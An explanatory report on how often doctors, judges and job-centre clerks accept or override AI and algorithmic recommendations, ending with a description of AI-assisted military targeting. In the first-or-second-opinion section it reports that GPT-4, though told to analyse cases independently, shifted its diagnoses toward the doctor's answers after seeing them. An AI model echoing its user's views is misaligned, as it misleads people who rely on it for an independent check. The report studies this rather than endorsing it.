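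A third design plants recommendations that the researchers know are wrong. This shows whether people check the advice, and it is especially useful when a system's real errors are too rare to study. Of the three recruiters compared earlier, reordering the list would identify the two who start from the ranking, but only a planted error would show which of them accepts the recommendation without checking it.

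A test that uses planted errors also needs a comparison group that judges the same cases without advice. In the 95 percent example, about 85 of every 100 AI errors pass the check, but a person working alone would have got 20 of those cases wrong anyway, so the advice accounts for the other 65.

Few medical studies report such figures. Jackson and colleagues' review included 18 studies that measured what clinicians did with the advice. Of these, 8 measured agreement, 7 measured changed decisions, and only 2 measured how often clinicians followed wrong advice. Planting errors in a working hospital would also be dangerous unless someone could reliably catch them before they reached a patient.

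### Judging independently

Berger and colleagues studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI assess each case separately, and the AI gives no advice. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also without AI advice, breaks the tie.

In the two-option example, a second person who is right in 80 percent of cases would settle about 21 of the 26 disagreements correctly. Final accuracy would be about 93 percent, compared with 88 percent for the person who sees the advice. Only 36 percent of the AI's errors would go uncorrected. These figures assume that the second person's mistakes are also independent.

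Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It beat giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But a computer paired up people's recorded answers, so the study does not show how coworkers would behave if they knew someone else might break the tie.

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person with AI advice | Second person breaking the tie |
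|---|---|---|
| AI right: share siding with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: share rejecting its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice switched from their first answers in only about 29 percent of disagreements, far less than the 81 percent in the worked example. They rejected a lot of good advice, but they resisted bad advice better than the second person did. Independent judging did better because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. With a less accurate AI, the advantage could disappear.

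The second person rejected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers, probably because some cases mislead both people and machines. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion study, found that the benefit depends on how closely human and AI judgments are correlated. Hospitals and courts would also have to pay for the extra opinions, since the first person and the AI disagreed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

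Under this arrangement, a person reaches every final answer without seeing the AI's. The AI still affects the outcome, because when its answer differs from the first person's, the case goes to the second person, whose answer replaces the first.

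## How often doctors accept AI recommendations

Studies differ widely on how often doctors accept correct advice from AI. In one, dermatologists took it in only 10 percent of the cases they had got wrong. In another, ear doctors did so in about 85 percent. Doctors also accept a good deal of wrong advice, which overall rates of agreement with the AI don't distinguish from correct advice.

### When doctors and AI disagree

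Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to diagnose the same 100 eardrum images twice. Three were professors of otology (ear medicine), and ten were senior or junior residents. The first time, they worked without help. Three months later, they also saw an AI's diagnosis, shown as a single label without a score, much as in version B of the treatment example. The AI's main diagnosis was right for 95 of the 100 images.

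The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and they switched to the AI's answer in 395 of those, or 79.2 percent. They accepted the AI's answer more often across all readings, about 89 percent of the time, because they had agreed with it from the start in the other 801. Between the two sessions, 384 diagnoses went from wrong to right and 46 went from right to wrong.

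The AI did not necessarily cause all of these changes. In 33 of the 46 lost diagnoses, the clinician's first answer had matched the AI's, so she changed her mind against its advice. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary variation when someone reads the same image twice. The same variation probably explains some of the 395 switches, since a resident who misread an image in the first session might have read it correctly in the second without help. The clinicians may also have learned something in the three months between sessions.

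Even so, the improvement was too large to be mostly due to chance. Junior residents went from 54.4 to 86.6 percent correct, senior residents from 65.0 to 93.8 percent, and professors from 78.7 to 89.7 percent. None of the groups matched the AI's 95 percent. When clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 33 of 104 cases, so most of them would have done better by accepting all of its diagnoses.

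The clinicians had a minute for each image, but the median reading took three seconds, with or without the AI. That speed doesn't by itself show that they accepted the AI's recommendations without checking them, because a doctor who needs three seconds to make a diagnosis may not need longer to check one.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found far less switching in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then showed them an AI's advice and let them reconsider. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.04 percent). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6 percent). Accuracy rose by only about 1 percent.

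The dermatologists kept 85.6 percent of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but this alone doesn't show good judgment, because a doctor who ignored every recommendation would keep 100 percent. They gave up 14.4 percent of their correct answers and a smaller share of their wrong ones. Küper and colleagues found slightly stronger reliance on correct advice overall, but the dermatologists mostly kept their first answers.

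The 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) fell between these extremes. Each answered a question, saw the answer of an AI that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and then gave a final answer. The table compares the three studies. The switching figures for Yi and colleagues are estimates from their published counts.

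| Study | Doctor wrong, AI right: share who took the AI's answer | Doctor right, AI wrong: share who gave up the right answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | About 85% | About 30% | +26 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | 64% | 35% | +12 points |
| Küper and colleagues | 10% | 14% | +1 point |

The doctors who gained most from the AI also gave up many correct answers to it. They still gained overall because the AI was right much more often than wrong when their answers differed. In the ear study, the clinicians gave up only 13 correct diagnoses when their answers differed from the AI's, because it was wrong about just five images.

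### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers often plant errors to see what happens when an AI is wrong. Sánchez (2026) describes a well-known early example in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

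| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. As Sánchez points out, the AI's error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient was at risk.

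Sánchez mentions another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount with either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general readiness to take advice.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

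Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The raw gap is 11.6 percentage points, but the trial reports an effect of 14.0 points after using a statistical model to adjust for other differences between the groups. With 22 physicians in each group, some differences are likely to remain despite random assignment. If those who received the flawed advice happened to be slightly better diagnosticians, for example, the raw gap would understate the harm. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted effect is 8.3 to 19.7 points, which includes the raw gap.

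Neither figure measures how often physicians followed wrong advice. Under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence on each side and for sensible next steps, so a physician could lose points without adopting the AI's diagnosis. The average also understates the effect of each error, because only about 70 percent of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and half of the cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the raw drop on the cases with errors was about 23 points.

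The trial found that physicians who had taken the course were still vulnerable. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 short cases. The AI was wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted about 84 percent of the correct recommendations and 50 percent of the wrong ones.

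After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right, so they could have noticed that it was wrong more often than not. They still accepted about two-thirds of its recommendations. They gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average, but accepted half of them. These rates can't be directly compared with those in the first table, because nobody recorded what the participants would have chosen alone. The cases were also not meant to test diagnostic skill, and most of the participants were nurses.

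Giving doctors the evidence behind a recommendation can make them more likely to accept a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it.

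Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when they thought its sources supported it (77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they didn't). Perceived support was a useful signal overall, since the AI was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66 percent of the others. But the physicians judged support for themselves, and those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

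This result raises a concern about the FDA's approach to clinical software, which relies on professionals being able to review the basis for a recommendation. These physicians reviewed that basis, and they were most likely to accept a wrong answer when the review seemed to go well.

Doctors can also be misled when an AI recommends nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, readers found a median of 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent when working with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. If the effect is real, acceptance rates based only on the AI's flags won't reflect it, because a reader who overlooks an unflagged cancer has not accepted any recommendation.

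### First opinion or second opinion

A hospital could try to protect doctors' judgment by asking them to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses first. In the other, doctors wrote down their own answers, then pasted them into the AI with the case. The AI could then compare their answers with its own and criticize both.

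Doctors scored 85 percent with the AI as a first opinion, 82 percent with it as a second opinion, and 75 percent without AI. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

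In the second-opinion group, these more practical scores improved in 52 cases after doctors saw the AI's answers, got worse in 12 and stayed the same in 83. So doctors who had committed to an answer first still changed it, sometimes for the worse.

Seeing the doctor's answers also affected the AI's own, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze each case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, they compared the AI's diagnoses with the three that doctors had first written down. The AI's list contained all three in 3 percent of cases when it had not seen a doctor's answers, and in 48 percent when it had. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24 to 52 percent.

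The AI's output had apparently shifted toward the doctor's opinion, as a person's judgment shifts toward an anchor. Everett and colleagues made this comparison only after noticing the pattern in transcripts, so it needs a proper test. If the effect is real, a doctor who thinks the AI has independently supported her view may be reading her own opinion repeated back to her. A high acceptance rate would then partly measure the doctor's influence on the AI. Hospitals could avoid this by having the software answer before it receives the doctor's opinion.

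An earlier trial with the same cases found almost no benefit from AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure whether the physicians failed to get good answers from GPT-4 or saw good answers and didn't use them.

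Everett and colleagues credit their better result to how they designed the collaboration. That may be right, but their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8 percent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial.

### Hospitals and clinics

Nearly all of these figures come from studies that used images or written cases. Only 2 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics, and in 12 the researchers controlled the advice. In an experiment, the doctor reads every recommendation, nobody interrupts her and a mistake hurts no one. A working doctor has more reason to be careful but less time, so it is hard to predict whether she would accept recommendations more or less often.

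Evidence from hospitals is limited. Jackson and colleagues cite two systems in use, one that guided the prevention of blood clots in hospitalized children and another that supported triage in emergency departments. They report that clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgment, and that patients' outcomes did not change. If so, it would be hard to argue that those rankings were in effect the decisions.

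In other settings, doctors act on what an AI shows them. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients in which an AI pointed out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with the AI's help and in 40.4 percent without it. The trial did not measure how often doctors accepted the AI's suggestions, but detection could hardly have risen so much if they had ignored them.

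A very high override rate can be appropriate for routine alerts. Hundreds of US hospitals, for example, used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In an independent test covering 38,455 hospital stays, only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. A doctor with perfect judgment would override 88 of every 100 alerts. One who overrode only 50 would treat at least 38 patients for a condition they didn't have. An individual doctor can't easily work out the right rate, because she sees alerts one patient at a time.

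Long-term use may also change the doctor's own judgment, which experiments treat as a fixed baseline. After four Polish centers introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before. Sánchez warns that the study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If doctors do lose skill, they will become less able to catch the AI's errors, even if their acceptance rate stays the same.

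### What moves the rate

Of the ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that examined whether expertise affects how often people agree with AI advice, five found that experts agreed less often than beginners and five found no clear relationship. In the ear study, professors switched in 66 percent of disagreements, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior residents.

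The professors began almost 14 points ahead of the senior residents and finished 4 points behind, partly because their caution led them to reject correct advice. Yi and colleagues suggest that the AI may also have led some professors to diagnose one of the study's two main diseases in ears that had neither. But professors switched to a wrong AI diagnosis only twice, so this can explain few of the 15 correct diagnoses they lost.

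Expertise may matter more when the AI is wrong. In two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. Clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it, which is sensible as long as their confidence matches their accuracy.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer first, as Küper and colleagues' dermatologists did, but took correct advice more than six times as often. So although committing first might also make doctors more stubborn, it can't explain the dermatologists' very low rate.

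Time pressure can make clinicians rely more on AI without making them switch more often from a correct judgment to a wrong one. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians' unaided diagnoses worse, but those with an AI made up the loss by relying on it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined pathologists' estimates of the share of tumor cells in a sample. In 560 estimates made with AI support, the pathologists moved to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, and 38 of those moves turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. These harmful moves made up about 7 percent of estimates with or without time pressure, but under pressure the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

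Acceptance also depends on the consequences of an error. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76 percent of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if an AI called a harmless-looking lesion malignant. If the AI called a suspicious lesion benign, 73 percent said they would be no less likely to take one. These are stated intentions, but they make sense if missing a cancer is much worse than taking an unnecessary biopsy. A single acceptance rate would not show this difference.

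Showing doctors a list instead of one answer does not guarantee that they will use the advice better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with either a standard AI answer or a list of five possible diagnoses. Compared with no AI, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the standard answer and 2.5 points higher with the list, but neither difference was statistically significant. The scoring favored the list because it counted a physician as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere in her top five. In the treatment example, version A gives the doctor more to consider than version B, but she may not weigh it well.

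Explanations have mixed effects too. Jackson and colleagues' review included 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

Sánchez suggests that how often doctors accept AI advice depends largely on how hard it is to check. A doctor can check a flagged spot in a colonoscopy by looking at it, but checking the diagnosis of a complicated illness may take nearly as much thought as making it. This is a hypothesis, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, H the harm avoided by catching it, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as H. Leaving aside the risk of overturning good advice, checking is worthwhile if p × d × H is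 greater than c.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases and a check catches 70 percent of its errors. The doctor then catches one error in about every 29 checks. If each check takes three seconds, the median time per image in the ear study, she spends about a minute and a half per error caught. If each check takes about ten and a half minutes, as a case did in Everett and colleagues' first-opinion group, she spends five hours per error caught. If the AI were wrong in only 5 of every 1,000 cases, checks of that longer length would take her fifty hours per error caught.

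A busy doctor who stops checking at that point may be using her time well, and her patients may benefit. But if the hospital still says that she weighs each recommendation, it is making her responsible for work it has not given her time to do.

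## How often judges and officials follow algorithmic recommendations

Researchers can count how often judges follow an algorithm's recommendations, but they have much more trouble working out whether the judges should have followed them, because a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns what that person would have done if released.

### From a score to a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. By 2022, courts throughout 11 states and in 228 counties elsewhere used such tools, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). Most of these tools are much simpler than recent medical AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre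 and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and finds that most tools rely on traditional statistics instead of machine learning.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe how one tool, in a large mid-Atlantic city, produces a recommendation:

- It adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges, for a total of 0 to 30.
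- It groups the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6.
- It recommends detention if the score for new crime is 6. Otherwise it recommends release, with or without regular check-ins.

The first two steps only order defendants by risk. The third requires someone to choose a cutoff, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a normative rather than empirical choice. As in the mole example, the right cutoff depends on how bad each mistake is. A defendant with a 35 percent risk should be detained if releasing someone who commits a crime is three times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't have. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the defendant should be released.

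### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomized field trial of a risk tool in a working court, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A formula then combines the scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources, to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

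Court staff calculated a recommendation for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Since a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, the assignment was effectively random. The analysis covers 1,891 cases. A single judge heard all of them (Harvard Gazette, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

This design lets researchers compare the judge's decisions with recommendations the judge never saw. The percentages below come from the counts in an early version of the main analysis, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

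| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge chose a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge went against slightly more than 30 percent of the recommendations. Based on the counts, that figure fits the cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation. When the judge had seen it, the rate was about 24 percent.

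Most of the agreement behind the 75.5 percent acceptance rate would therefore have existed without the advice. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Without the advice, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30 of every 100 cases, so the advice removed fewer than one in five of those disagreements. The advice seems to have changed which defendants had to pay cash bail, but the judge required it about equally often with and without the advice.

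The algorithm's advice did not detectably change the share of the judge's decisions that were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge sets bail for someone who would have attended court and committed no crime, or gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

Following the tool automatically would have been worse, mainly because more people would have faced unnecessary bail. The tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 percent. James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to have been set "too harsh". The county could correct this by moving the cutoff.

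### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in the mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. The Dane County judge, when shown the advice, departed from it at similar rates: 11 percent for signature bonds and 48 percent for cash bail.

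The judges in the city detained about as many defendants as the tool recommended, but not always the same ones. Out of every 100 defendants, they detained about 10 whom the tool would have released, and released about 9 whom it would have detained. They rejected a far larger share of the detention advice than of the release advice because the tool recommended detention in only 16 percent of cases.

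These judges did respond to the tool. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Defendants just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so most of that drop probably comes from what the tool showed the judges. The displayed score also changed from 5 to 6 at that point, so it is hard to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

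To find out whether the overrides improved decisions, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 83 with the lowest scores instead. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order gets the same result, so a judge does better or worse than the tool only if she releases different people.

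Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the tool.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a judge's override rate is a poor measure of her skill. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and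 money, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

### What researchers cannot observe

Both studies had to deal with the selective-labels problem: researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom 16 commit a crime. A researcher might assume that the same share of the 20 jailed defendants, or 4 people, would have committed a crime if released. But perhaps the judge jailed those 20 because they had threatened a witness, which the score ignores, and 10 of them would have committed a crime. The researcher would then credit the judge with preventing 4 crimes instead of 10, and following the tool would look safer than it was.

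Random assignment let Ben-Michael and colleagues test whether the advice helped without making this assumption. The groups with and without advice should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble after release. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, she must be setting unnecessary bail for fewer of them. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either. The trial did not directly test the tool acting alone, so they could only calculate a range of possible results for it.

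Angelova and colleagues relied on the city's nearly random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show roughly how such defendants behave. They extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released every low-scoring defendant. Without this step, they could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

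A second difficulty, the omitted-payoff problem, is that judges may have aims that researchers do not measure. When sentencing, a judge may want to punish a serious crime or deter other people, as well as prevent reoffending. If she imprisons someone who is unlikely to reoffend, a study that measures only reoffending will count her decision as a mistake, even if she predicted the risk accurately.

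This problem is smaller in bail decisions when the law allows only one aim. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crime, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A judge might still have aims that the law forbids, and they acknowledge that such a judge does worse by the law's standard but may not have misjudged anyone's risk.

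### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. The Dane County result comes from one judge, who may resemble the best 10 percent of judges in the other study. The city also used a different tool, which it had built itself, tested on local defendants and updated several times.

The judges also worked with different information. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family from the defense, or about the arrest from the prosecutor. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there. A judge who has more information that the tool lacks has a better chance of improving on it.

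The two methods could give opposite results even for the same judge and tool, because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations while Angelova and colleagues tested its ranking. Suppose two of ten defendants would commit a crime if released. The tool ranks those two as the riskiest, but its cutoff is so low that it recommends bail for five people, which makes three mistakes. A judge sets bail for two people, only one of whom would commit a crime, so she makes two mistakes: one unnecessary bail and one crime she failed to prevent. She does better than the tool's recommendations, but worse than its ranking, because the tool would make no mistakes if it also chose only two people.

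This would fit Greiner's explanation that the Dane County tool was too harsh. Only the trial tested whether giving a judge advice improves decisions. The mid-Atlantic study shows that most overrides were mistaken, but it had no comparison group of judges working without the tool, so it doesn't show whether the tool improved or worsened their decisions.

### Differences between judges and over time

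Judges differ widely in how often they follow algorithmic recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges' ages, previous jobs and districts explained some of this variation, but half of it remained unexplained.

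Judges who usually followed the algorithm's advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, but Anwar and colleagues found no difference in reoffending between the two groups of defendants. If that finding is right, the stricter judges were jailing many people with little benefit to public safety.

How often judges follow recommendations also varies with the charge. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool estimates only whether defendants will return to court, and it recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of cases. Judges followed that recommendation in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases.

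A judge who rejects this advice may be worried about violence, which the tool does not predict, though Imai and colleagues listed New York among the states whose law told judges to consider only the risk of missing court. The racial pattern is harder to defend. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for nearly identical shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants. When it did, judges followed the recommendation for 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants.

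The Data Collaborative for Justice links this gap to judges' tendency to give too much weight to risk factors correlated with race. For example, judges were less likely to follow recommendations to release people who had earlier convictions or no stable home. The tool had already counted these facts, so a judge who holds them against the defendant counts them twice.

Judges do not seem to become more dependent on these tools with experience. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool on judges declined over time. In Kentucky, Esthappan reports, Stevenson found that judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply as official support for them weakened. These findings are evidence against the worry that people inevitably check a system less as they get used to it, at least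 when following it remains optional.

Esthappan's interviews with 27 judges in four courts suggest why judges follow the tool's advice in some cases and ignore it in others. One judge said that when he was in a hurry he went straight to the score. Another sometimes used it to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Judges who released someone against the tool's advice risked public anger if that person then committed a crime, but they faced no political consequences for being harsher than it advised. Using the tool to deflect blame for an unpopular decision is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a machine's failure.

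### Polish job centers

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and picked from fixed answers. The software scored the answers and recommended a group. Clerks could change the recommendation, but did so in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

HIIG reports that 33 percent of unemployed people received profile III, which shut them out of most programs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people could not appeal.

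The low override rate understates how often the clerks made the decision themselves. Some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted and then accepted the software's recommendation, which counted as agreement. A judge who receives a finished risk score has less opportunity to do this, and less need, because she can reject the recommendation openly.

Several differences could explain why judges used that power more often:

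- **Time.** Heavy workloads limited what clerks could do, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor. But bail judges are rushed too, so time pressure alone is a weak explanation.
- **Status.** A judge has legal authority of her own and a tradition of independence. Clerks worked under pressure from their organizations, with little training and unclear guidelines.
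- **Justification.** Clerks had to give a reason only if they changed the profile, which made agreement the easier choice. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could override for any reason. In the courtrooms Esthappan observed, a judge could say "despite the risk score" and add a brief comment.
- **An adversary.** A defense lawyer can argue that a score is too high, while an unemployed person usually faced the clerk alone. Yet mid-Atlantic judges often overrode the tool without a prosecutor present, and before hearing from the defense.

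Status and the need for justification seem the most plausible of these explanations, but comparing two such different institutions cannot separate their effects. The clerks may also have had less to compare the recommendation with, because the three profiles arrived with the software, whereas judges made bail decisions long before anyone scored defendants.

### Is the human check a formality?

The court studies contradict the general claim that human review of algorithmic recommendations is a formality. Judges rejected roughly half of the recommendations for bail or detention in both Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, and 70 percent of the recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies in New York, and their decisions determined whether those defendants went home. The claim is much more plausible in Poland, where clerks rarely changed a profile and people could not appeal.

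Frequent overrides support the view that the judge is making the decision and should answer for it, but they do not show that her involvement improves decisions. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city exercised real control and used it badly. The human check harmed any defendant whom the tool would have released but a judge jailed because of an out-of-state address.

Requiring judges to follow the tool would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also stop the best judges from correcting the tool's errors. A court cannot easily limit overrides to the judges who use them well, because Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

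## AI-nominated targets and the people who approve them

Courts record both an algorithm's advice and the judge's decision, so researchers can count how often the two differ. Armed forces do not appear to publish such records for AI-nominated targets, and may not always keep them. The evidence therefore comes from anonymous soldiers, official statements, press reports and experiments in which no lives are at stake.

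### From data to strike

Military planners call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain". Analysts collect information, such as drone video and intercepted calls, and someone nominates a target, or proposes it for attack. Others check the intelligence, estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. Dan Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, under British doctrine, a legal adviser tells the commander whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser gives a view on whether it would be wise.

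The main US system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. In a talk quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how Maven can also suggest which unit should attack a target, with which munitions and from which direction.

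| Step | What people do | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Study images, signals and communications | Merges the sources and marks possible vehicles or people |
| Nominate | Propose a target | Suggests targets and ranks them by priority |
| Plan | Choose a unit, a weapon and a route | Suggests all three |
| Review | Check the intelligence, the law and the likely consequences | Compares the file with other intelligence |
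| Approve | Accept or reject the strike | Nothing, if the system only supports decisions |

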